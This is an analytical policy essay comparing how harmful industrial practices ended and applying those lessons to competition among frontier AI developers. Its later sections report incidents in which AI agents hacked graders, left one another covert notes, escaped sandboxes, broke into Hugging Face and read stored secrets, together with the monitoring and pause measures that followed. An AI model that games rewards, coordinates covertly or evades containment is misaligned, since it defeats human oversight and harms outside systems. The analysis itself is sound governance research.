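In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By the late 1990s the average was less than one. These shutdowns, called scrams, protect the reactor when something goes wrong, so having fewer of them usually means that equipment and staff are performing better.

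It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules on training and equipment. Many reactors were new in the early 1980s, and their operators learned with experience. Owners also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns, because they lose power sales when a reactor is idle. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that nearly all the firms in concentrated industries tend to join such programmes at the same time, which makes the programmes' effects harder to measure. No comparable group of American reactors operated without INPO.

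The evidence is better for some of INPO's narrower campaigns. Generator faults caused about five unplanned shutdowns a year across the industry between 1999 and 2003, up from an average of two. INPO's inspectors began reviewing generators in 2004 and stopped once performance improved. This is INPO's own account, and some of the improvement might have happened anyway, but the timing is consistent with the reviews having helped. INPO probably also deserves a substantial share of the credit for the wider fall, because it spread lessons from each failure to every plant.

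The improvement has not been steady. INPO reported a worsening trend in shutdowns in 2024, which it traced to four systems, including the main transformers and the systems that supply water to the reactor. For 2025, the NRC put five of the 95 US reactors in the second of its five performance categories, which means extra inspections (Davies, 2026, *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*).

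The number of shutdowns is also an incomplete measure of safety. At Davis-Besse the acid did its damage while the reactor was running.

### Why INPO had more power over its members

| | Responsible Care before certification | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | about 180 firms, with most chemical companies outside | every company operating a nuclear plant |
| Inspection | each firm assessed itself | teams drawn partly from other operators |
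| Pressure on weak performers | criticism from other firms, and offers of help | criticism from other firms, higher premiums, and a possible report to the NRC |
| Cost of staying out | loss of the programme's good name | probable loss of insurance |
| Lobbying | its parent association lobbied for the industry | INPO did not lobby |

Companies in both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone cannot explain the difference. But nuclear operators had more to lose, because another meltdown anywhere might have closed all their plants, whereas chemical makers could expect to stay in business after an accident at a rival's plant. Chemical makers could also protect their reputation through public relations, without cutting pollution.

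INPO does not lobby because lobbying would damage its credibility. The American Petroleum Institute, by contrast, both lobbied for oil companies and wrote their safety standards. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that almost any operator could meet those standards, and an industry representative described them as the "lowest common denominator".

The nuclear operators were few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, and similar enough to inspect one another's plants. The NRC also backed their self-policing, though it was not always a strict regulator. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a critical report by a campaign group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. INPO sometimes resisted the NRC too. In a letter to the NRC, INPO (1989) objected to the agency's use of performance figures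 to compare and pressure plants. But a utility that ignored INPO still risked an order to close.

Two industries are too few to show exactly how much each of these conditions mattered. One clue is that adding outside inspection alone had no measurable effect on chemical makers after 2005. The industry still had no heavy penalty for firms that stayed out or did badly.

Competition did less to cause nuclear operators' earlier neglect of safety than it did to cause the neglect in the other histories. In 1979 most electric utilities were regulated monopolies, so a company that spent more on safety did not lose customers to a rival. Complacency and poor communication explain the neglect better. In September 1977 a relief valve at the Davis-Besse plant stuck open and misled the operators about how much water was in the reactor. They recovered in time, but nobody made sure that other plants learned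 from the incident. Eighteen months later the same kind of failure misled the operators at Three Mile Island.

Chemical makers did compete, but competition does not explain why members lagged, because non-members faced the same market and sped up their emission cuts more than members did after 1990. INPO's record gives little evidence about whether self-policing can restrain firms that would lose business by being careful, which is a weakness in proposals for an AI counterpart to INPO. Some American utilities now compete, but INPO reports that they still share information about failures, and it expects them not to use what they learn for competitive advantage.

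## What ended the practices, compared across the cases

Nuclear operators inspected one another's plants, with backing from an insurer and a regulator. In most of the other cases, the government went further and forced every firm to change.

In the table below, an industry "knew" from the year its leading firms had good evidence of the harm. The end dates are for the United States unless the row names another place. Car makers and self-policing industries have two rows each because their practices persisted for different reasons.

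| History | Industry knew | Practice ended | Lag in years | Why it persisted | Decisive mechanism | Supporting mechanisms | Extra cost of the substitute | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose buyout lending | 2001 | 2007, for a time | 6 | competition, and fees on loans the banks sold on | none; a crash removed the buyers | none | no substitute; a careful bank lost the loan | loose lending, back by 2020 |
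| White phosphorus matches | 1845 (Europe) | 1913 | 68 | competition, some concealment | binding rule (tax) | substitute, shared patent | under 5 per cent | toy fireworks, until at least 1925 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 | 1996 | 71 | profit, protected by control of research | binding rule | catalytic converters, independent science | under 2 cents a gallon | fuel for small aircraft |
| Cars without basic safety equipment | 1956 | 1968 | 12 | doubts about demand, perhaps pressure from General Motors | binding rule | Nader's book and the scandal over detectives | no reliable figure | cars without airbags, until the 1990s |
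| Cars without effective exhaust controls | about 1955 | 1975 | 20 | alleged collusion | binding rule | devices from outside firms | no reliable figure | undersized diesel tanks in Europe |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1996 (rich countries) | 22 | profit more than competition | binding rule (treaty) | new science, substitutes, aid to poorer countries | price five to ten times higher | use as raw materials, illegal production |
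| Asbestos | 1935 | about 1994, nearly | 59 | profit with concealment | probably liability | workplace limits, substitutes | no reliable figure | American chlorine plants, building materials in Asia |
| Cigarette makers' joint denial | 1953 | 1998 | 45 | collusion to protect profit | liability (the states' suits) | insider disclosure, Liggett's defection | does not apply | cigarettes, and some misleading claims |
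| Chemical plants' toxic emissions | by 1984 | no end; down by nearly half by 1996 | none | little to gain from cutting them | none established | the shared standard had no measurable benefit | often new equipment | the remaining emissions |
| Nuclear operators' failure to share lessons | 1979 | late 1990s, gradually | about 20 | complacency, poor communication | probably a shared standard with sanctions | federal regulator, insurer | does not apply | lapses such as Davis-Besse |

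### How long the practices lasted

The lags range from 6 to 71 years. Three of the four longest were for leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes, whose makers hid evidence or paid for much of the research on their own products. The other was for matches, where doctors published the evidence early and governments caused most of the delay.

Governments usually took longer to adopt a rule than firms took to comply with it. Binding rules ended five of the practices. The lags for those five total 193 years, of which about 153 passed before a government adopted the decisive rule. American match makers then had fifteen months to comply. Petrol took much longer, with 23 years between the first federal limits on lead and the final ban.

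### Restraint by a single firm

In these cases, restraint by a single producer never ended a harmful practice across a whole industry. Ford stopped promoting safety within a year, and the Salvation Army sold its match factory to a competitor.

Two firms had more influence. Johnson Wax led other companies away from CFC sprays, which had a cheap substitute, but growth in other uses of CFCs soon cancelled the gain. The cigarette makers' denial depended on all of them maintaining it, so Liggett's admission in 1997 helped end it. Even Liggett made that admission only when lawsuits threatened to bankrupt the company.

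### Rules that failed or went too far

Binding rules were decisive for five of the eight practices that clearly ended. The exceptions were buyout lending, asbestos and the cigarette makers' denial, though even the cigarette settlement works much like a tax.

But many binding rules fail at first. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a student note in the *Washington University Law Review*, describes how this happened with steamboats. Congress passed its first steamboat safety act in 1838. The act had local judges appoint the inspectors and required "suitable" lifeboats without saying how many. In 1852 the *Henry Clay* burned on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, probably with a valid licence. A second act that year specified boiler tests and required engineers to hold licences, but left enforcement to local officials. In 1865 the *Sultana*,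 overloaded and with a badly patched boiler, exploded and killed more than 1,700 people. Congress's third attempt, in 1871, created a national inspection service.

Britain went too far in the other direction. From 1865 a person with a red flag had to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle, which could go no faster than two miles an hour in towns. Parliament wrote the law for steam engines weighing up to fourteen tons, but it also covered the much lighter motor cars of the 1890s. Carriage operators and railways had lobbied for the law. Parliament dropped the flag requirement in 1896. Critics have long said Britain lost its lead in car making because of the law, though Lindsey does not try to prove it.

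### Lawsuits and disclosures

Liability came after most of the harm from asbestos and cigarettes. The French match monopoly, by contrast, had to compensate sick workers while it was still selling the matches that made them sick, and as part of the state it could not escape these payments through bankruptcy. Nuclear operators also paid for poor safety in advance, through higher insurance premiums.

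Insider disclosure was important only in the cigarette case, where it gave the states' lawyers evidence and helped them find more, and even there it did not end the practice by itself. In the other cases the crucial evidence mostly came from outsiders, such as John Andrews for matches and Clair Patterson for lead. Outsiders can need protection as much as employees do. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), a collection of case studies, describes scientists who lost funding, faced legal threats or were demoted after warning of a hazard. It suggests extending whistleblower laws to such scientists.

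### Firms that came to support rules

Diamond Match, DuPont and several large oil refiners supported rules once they had a substitute or the equipment to do without the harmful product. But DuPont already had possible substitutes for CFCs when it fought the EPA's 1980 proposal. A leading firm with a substitute seems to support a rule mainly when it already expects one. Before then, supporting a rule risks sales the firm could have kept.

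Large firms also support rules for other reasons. The biggest American meatpackers opposed federal inspection until Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* (1906) destroyed public trust in their products. According to Lindsey, they then accepted it on condition that taxpayers paid for it. Inspection reassured their customers and was harder on small competitors. A leading firm's support is therefore weak evidence that a rule will reduce harm.

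### Shared standards without sanctions

Responsible Care did not measurably cut pollution while it lacked penalties, and the cigarette makers' understanding not to compete on health claims lasted only about three years. Geneticists did better in the 1970s, according to the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). They had learned to combine DNA from different organisms and feared that modified microbes might cause cancer. Leading researchers asked everyone to suspend the riskiest experiments, and university and industry laboratories complied, although no law required it. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on conditions for resuming the work.

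The geneticists were a small group who broadly agreed about the danger, and they asked only for a temporary pause. A later attempt to restrain the editing of human embryos was less successful. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of gene-edited babies. He had breached his country's regulations, and colleagues who knew of the plan had not stopped him. By then the field was larger, more money was involved, and scientists disagreed about the ethics as well as the safety.

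### Whether it took a disaster

Sudden disasters led to the chemical industry's Responsible Care program and the nuclear operators' inspections, but the deaths at the tetraethyl lead plants in 1924 led only to temporary restrictions. The ozone hole alarmed the public before anyone could identify its victims. Match workers, insulation workers and smokers fell ill one at a time, so change depended on someone counting the cases.

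The number of deaths does not reliably predict the policy response. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that campaigners used to argue for new policies. The Three Mile Island accident did too little harm to measure, yet no new American reactor began construction for decades afterward. Utilities had already cancelled many reactors before the accident. Covid-19 killed millions of people, and some suspect it came from a laboratory, but AI Impacts found no significant change in policy on research with dangerous viruses.

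The steamboats fit this pattern. Congress passed the 1852 act 33 days after a fire on the *Henry Clay* killed at least seventy people, but took almost six years to act after the far deadlier *Sultana* disaster. Lindsey suggests that the *Henry Clay* attracted attention because it sank close to New York and many of the dead were wealthy. Congress is unlikely to have written such a detailed law in 33 days, so the wreck probably sped up the passage of an existing bill.

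### How far to trust the comparison

These histories are a biased sample, because nearly all of them concern practices that ended. A mechanism that seems decisive here may have failed in industries left out of the sample. The surviving uses in the table's last column partly make up for this, because the rules or lawsuits that had worked elsewhere did not apply to several of them, such as white phosphorus in toy fireworks. This supports the idea that those rules and lawsuits mattered. But lawmakers tend to exempt uses that are hard to replace, so the lack of a rule only partly explains why these uses survived.

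The sample also leaves out false alarms. All the case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume (2001) concerned warnings that governments had ignored. The editors invited industry to suggest cases of needless precaution and found none suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined 88 alleged examples and accepted four as false alarms, including the American swine flu programme of 1976 and restrictions on the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and the science was unsettled for another third.

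Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count doesn't support so strong a conclusion. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was absent, so every unsettled case counted against the critics. They also left out excessive rules against real dangers, so the red flag law would not qualify, because heavy steam engines had killed people. Their figure of four out of 88 is a share of the complaints they found, not of all precautionary rules.

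Hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were. According to the environmental news site edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, the agency asked contributors to the first volume to judge decisions by the "spirit of the times". Applying that standard here shortens some of the lags. Dating the petrol industry's knowledge from Patterson's 1965 paper instead of the 1925 warnings cuts its lag from 71 years to 31. Dating the CFC makers' knowledge from the 1988 scientific panel cuts their lag from 22 years to 8. The asbestos lag does not change, because the executives' own letters date from 1935.

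The histories are also not fully independent. Six of the eight practices that clearly ended did so between 1968 and 1998, when American regulators and courts were unusually active, and General Motors and DuPont each appear in more than one history. Mechanisms also worked together, so calling one decisive is a judgement. That judgement is strongest for matches, where early bans worked even without a good substitute, and weakest for asbestos, whose use began to fall before most victims sued.

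### What other historians concluded

The European Environment Agency reports that in virtually all its cases, firms thought it profitable to continue. They would have thought so whether competition kept them from stopping or they simply wanted the profit, so the finding does not settle which remedy to use. The agency mainly advises acting on reasonable grounds for concern instead of waiting for proof. It also recommends taxes that rise as evidence of harm grows, and assurance bonds. Firms would pay for these bonds before any harm occurs, which could address the long delay and the bankruptcies that weakened the asbestos suits. But the agency studied some of the same industries, including leaded petrol and tobacco, so its report is only partly independent support for these findings.

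Barbara Freese, a former assistant attorney general in Minnesota, also covers several of the same industries in *Industrial-strength denial* (2020), which runs from the slave trade to climate change. She argues that ordinary people in profit-seeking companies can convince themselves to dismiss damning evidence, and that activists, lawyers, journalists and finally regulators overcame most of these denials. If she is right, a firm's internal records may understate what it had reason to know, because its managers had already convinced themselves that the evidence was wrong.

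Freese wants a more "muscular government". In her review of the book, *A More Muscular Government?* (Los Angeles Review of Books, 2020), Zining Mok objects that Freese neglects the public's part in tolerating slavery and climate denial, and that forceful regulation could feed populist resentment. The match and car histories partly support her first point, since buyers showed limited interest in paying for safety. But regulation did not need enthusiastic customers to work. The law requiring seat belts in every car stayed in force even though most drivers still weren't wearing them years later.

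Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, partly because people were already proposing them as models for governing AI. He finds that governments control physical things much more easily than knowledge or software. American export controls probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but determined users still got it, and American software firms lost sales. The industrial histories provide little evidence on this point, because most of the successful rules covered products that officials could count, tax or detect in the air. The main exception is buyout loans, which moved to unregulated lenders.

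Lindsey concludes that rules for new technologies need technical expertise, central oversight and a way to adapt. The Montreal Protocol had expert panels and limits that its members could tighten. The American match tax had central enforcement but needed little expertise and no later adjustment, because inspectors only had to check whether a match contained white phosphorus. Adaptability probably matters more when the harmful practice can change form.

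### When each mechanism worked

- Unilateral restraint had a wider effect when the substitute was cheap, or when the firm was breaking a collusive agreement.
- Binding rules worked when they covered all the important competitors, including importers, when breaking them cost more than the practice saved, and when officials could detect violations.
- Liability worked when claims reached firms that were still selling the product and could still pay, and when victims could prove what the firms had known.
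- Shared standards worked when knowledgeable inspectors checked every member and a firm that failed or left stood to lose its insurance or its licence to operate. The geneticists' pause held without penalties, but it was short and they agreed on the danger.
- Insider disclosure worked when lawyers or legislators were ready to use the evidence.
- Substitutes worked alone when they cost no more than the harmful product, as with spray propellants. Otherwise they needed a rule or the threat of lawsuits, even when the difference was only a few per cent.

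## What frontier AI developers keep doing under competitive pressure

Whether any of these mechanisms would work on frontier AI developers depends on what the developers do and why. Critics object to four practices. Developers may test new models too briefly before release. Their training can reward a model for satisfying a grader even when the model cheated. They make safety commitments they can relax if a rival moves first. They also run capable agents, models that act on their own with software tools, in test environments the agents can escape.

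### Testing, graders and conditional commitments

There is little evidence on how much time developers allow for testing new models. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers only days with new models, compared with months for earlier ones. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that competing developers treat safety tests as an obstacle, but it gives no testing times.

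Longer testing would not help if the tests checked for the wrong failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one task for a long time. The company's tests missed new kinds of failure, which appeared only after some staff began using the model. Earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but this one often kept looking for ways around them. OpenAI suspended access and wrote new tests.

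In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the model gets a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training strengthens the cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent broke into the testing system, copied the original and earned a high score. Such attempts became more common during one training run, which reinforced them.

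Developers set out their commitments in documents they write themselves. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development once a model reaches a "Critical" level of danger, "irrespective of deployment plans". An internal group recommends the safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. OpenAI also said that month it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

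That exception weakens the commitment. But when OpenAI found in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking, it slowed the model's training rather than rely on the exception. The company is now rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The break-in of July 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking ability.

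In May, agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had started leaving one another notes in an internal service that supplied software packages, and had found a way to reach the internet through it. An OpenAI team saw signs of both in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant the notes were. They closed the gaps they knew about, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again.

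The test contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages, 93 per cent were among these 198. The agents looked for the answers on other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into four accounts on four other services, and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords, in OpenAI's own systems.

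Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day.

Most of the agents already had the answer their grader required. They continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. A few refused to take part, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical".

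OpenAI had run the test without some of the safeguards it gives customers, to measure what the models could do. It later found that its usual instructions and software could make such break-ins more than a hundred times less likely. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimated that the current version would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

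Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff had accidentally given its models internet access, so the models had not escaped.

### What is known and what is forecast

The known harm includes break-ins, stolen data and the cost of repairs. OpenAI says the July incident did not affect its customers' data or its products. Catastrophic harm, such as people permanently losing control of AI systems, remains a forecast.

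Some people close to the technology think that forecast is likely enough to justify drastic action. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao has written that developers must coordinate a slowdown "to survive". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, says experts are divided between those who put the chance that AI will destroy civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent.

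His range leaves out experts who think the danger is much smaller or doubt that anyone can estimate it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI would probably spread through society gradually, as earlier technologies did, which would leave time to deal with its risks. They wrote before the July incident. President Trump also thinks the fears are overblown, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

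In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) argues that even a small chance of existential catastrophe from AI would justify large spending to reduce it. He starts from the $10 million at which American policymakers value a life, which makes removing a 1 per cent risk of death worth $100,000 a person, or $5,000 a year for twenty years. But this assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed a tenth, the same reasoning would justify $500 a year.

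AI today resembles CFCs in 1974, when chemists had described how the harm would happen but nobody had observed it. In the July incident, agents got around controls and worked together without permission. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening, so the incident is not evidence that agents could resist a determined effort to shut them down.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading developers published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They said each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. Nolan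 (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi reports 1,224 signatories and reproduces an early count by company. The percentages of staff who signed are rough because the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

| Company | Position on the statement | Early signatories | Share of staff |
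|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | endorsed it; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed | 546 | 9.8 per cent |
| OpenAI | endorsed it; its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed | 350 | 3.3 per cent |
| Google and Google DeepMind | DeepMind's chief strategy officer and head of AI safety signed | 199 | 1.9 per cent |
| Meta | its chief AI scientist signed | no exact count | unknown |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | "conspicuously missing" | no exact count | unknown |

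Anthropic had gone further in June, becoming the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped word the statement.

The signatories disagreed about what should follow. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted the developers to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but would rather have a plan than a panicked response in a crisis.

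Charles Prince and the Staffordshire potters asked the authorities to restrain their own businesses. The AI statement called only for preparation, so signing it required little of the companies. The statement is good evidence that many employees are worried, but weaker evidence that their employers would accept a binding limit. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

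OpenAI has since been somewhat more specific. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass a series of agreed thresholds, and argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. But it does not specify the first threshold, so nobody can yet tell how much the proposal would restrain OpenAI.

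### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI has twice paused some of its work without waiting for its rivals. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. During this time it strengthened its sandboxes and extended its monitoring.

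The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but found a gap in the controls and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Later that month, the company said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

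OpenAI says the August measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that its later pause hurt its competitive position. It has not given a dollar figure for the August delays or shown that it lost customers to rivals. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports expert estimates that the computing power for investigating the July break-in cost between $4 million and $15 million.

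The new monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A rival that monitors less can use that computing power for something else. This resembles the match makers' problem more than a two-week delay does, because the careful firm has higher costs for as long as it stays careful.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work on its own for a short time, but not that it could sustain a pause for a year. OpenAI kept selling its products during the August pause and continued other research. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since its agents had taken control of some of its own computers, a problem that even a company with no rivals would want to fix.

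### Two models of the race

Three OpenAI researchers, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), say in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that a company will develop AI responsibly if it expects to gain more from doing so than from cutting corners, given how likely it thinks its rival is to be responsible too. They identify five factors that make responsible development more likely. The table applies these factors to the imaginary firms used earlier. Each firm earned 8 if both stopped a harmful practice and 5 if both continued. If only one stopped, it earned 1 and its rival earned 10.

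| Factor | What has to change | Possible example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | a higher chance that the rival stops | inspectors confirm that the rival has paused |
| Shared upside | more than 8 when both stop | customers buy more because they trust AI |
| Low exposure | more than 1 for stopping alone | the pause is short |
| Low advantage | less than 10 for continuing alone | regulators fine a firm that continues |
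| Shared downside | less than 5 when both continue | courts make both firms pay for accidents |

Let *p* be the chance that the rival stops. A firm that stops expects 8*p* + 1(1 − *p*), and a firm that continues expects 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*). Stopping is the better choice only if *p* is more than 2, which is impossible, so trust alone cannot solve the problem. If the government charges any firm that continues a penalty of 3, stopping is better once *p* exceeds one half. If a firm that stops alone also earns 2 instead of 1, stopping is better whenever *p* is above zero.

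Askell and colleagues did not claim that competition must trap AI companies in a race to the bottom on safety. They noted that being first may bring little advantage, because followers can learn from the leader's research. Drug companies also want to be quick but usually avoid such a race, probably because regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive. Askell and colleagues expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because customers cannot easily judge its safety and accidents may harm people other than the customers.

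*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When a fixed total of resources is split among more firms, they spend a larger share of it on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

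When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to do them more harm than good. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AGI causes a catastrophe, in which every firm loses 100, no matter which one built it. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gains 15 and the others gain nothing.

| Outcome for a firm | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds AGI | 0 |
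| The firm builds it first | 0.8 × 15 − 0.2 × 100 = −8 |
| A rival builds it first | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |

Every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to build it anyway does better by trying to build it first. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, suggests this could explain why some AI leaders warn of disaster, ask for regulation and still spend billions on development.

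The result depends on what the firms believe. A firm might prefer to withdraw if it thought doing so would greatly reduce the chance of catastrophe. The LessWrong essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects the usual comparison and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the danger.

In the model, limiting each firm's computing power always slows the race. But when there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also raise the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because the firms have less computing power to use on safety. Merging firms could make the race safer, but it would also make it easier for them to collude, as the Justice Department accused four American car makers of doing to hold back exhaust controls. If one firm convincingly commits to going slower, its rivals in the model slow down too. OpenAI's pauses were not commitments of that kind, because the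 company decided for itself when to resume.

### Competition, collusion or profit

The leaders of frontier AI developers talk openly about the dangers of their products, and several want help to slow down together. This is some evidence that the developers, unlike the cigarette and asbestos companies, are not concealing dangers or agreeing to keep a harmful practice going. But they have not always disclosed incidents quickly. In September, OpenAI was still reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on government websites.

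Competition plausibly explains the speed of AI development. The developers say it does, and both models show how it could. But the developers' statements are weak evidence, since blaming rivals is more comfortable than admitting to a choice. Their support for rules is also mostly general, so their responses to particular bills are better evidence.

Competition explains the July break-in less well. OpenAI's own account attributes it to flaws in training, missing safeguards and poor handling of early warnings. It does not mention pressure from rivals, but that omission proves little because the company wrote the account itself. The events also fit what Barkett and colleagues call the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation gradually accepts warning signs because nothing terrible has happened yet. NASA engineers, for example, saw damaged seals on several space shuttle flights before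 a seal failure destroyed the *Challenger* in 1986. This drift can happen without anyone deciding that an accident is worth the profit, but pressure to move quickly makes it more likely, so competition may still have contributed.

| Practice | Strength of the evidence that it happens | Most likely reason it continues |
|---|---|---|
| Short testing | weak, mostly press reports | competition |
| Training that rewards cheating | strong, from OpenAI's own records | technical difficulty, made worse by haste |
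| Commitments that depend on rivals | strong for the wording, weak for its use | competition |
| Test environments that agents can leave | strong, from several developers | complacency and cost, perhaps with competition |

These causes call for different remedies. A rule that slowed every developer equally would relieve the pressure to shorten tests, but it would not by itself have led OpenAI to turn on the monitors it already had. Reward hacking would continue for a time even if the race stopped. About ten years ago, long before developers were racing as they are now, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle and collect the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course.

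## Agreements between AI developers, and competition law

Slowing AI development would give developers more time to study reward hacking, though it would not end the problem. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that developers slow down together, and customers sued within a week.

### Amodei's proposal and the lawsuit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those involved but more capable could take over the entire internet. He wanted developers to take enough time to make each model safe, not to stop training models. He thought that even an extra year or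 two could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan had three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators permanent access, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Democratic governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

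Amodei wrote that some conversations in the second step would need a narrow antitrust exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that some senators had already secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year, but Congress had not enacted one by September.

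Two days after the essay appeared, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in a federal court in northern California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and want triple damages and an order to stop. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as an acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's remark about an exemption as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking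 the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The plaintiffs have no internal documents, and the public statements don't prove that the companies agreed on a pace of development. Altman's refusal to wait shows that OpenAI was willing to work with its rivals, but the companies may have been sharing safety findings instead. The plaintiffs would also have to show that they got a worse product than they would have had otherwise, which is hard to prove because the models needed for comparison were never built.

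As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on the claims. If a judge lets the case go ahead, the plaintiffs could demand the companies' messages about their talks. Minnesota used the same power to obtain the cigarette makers' files.

### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiff to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefits. The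 government can prosecute serious violations as crimes, with up to ten years in prison, so Charles Prince's fear of jail had some basis.

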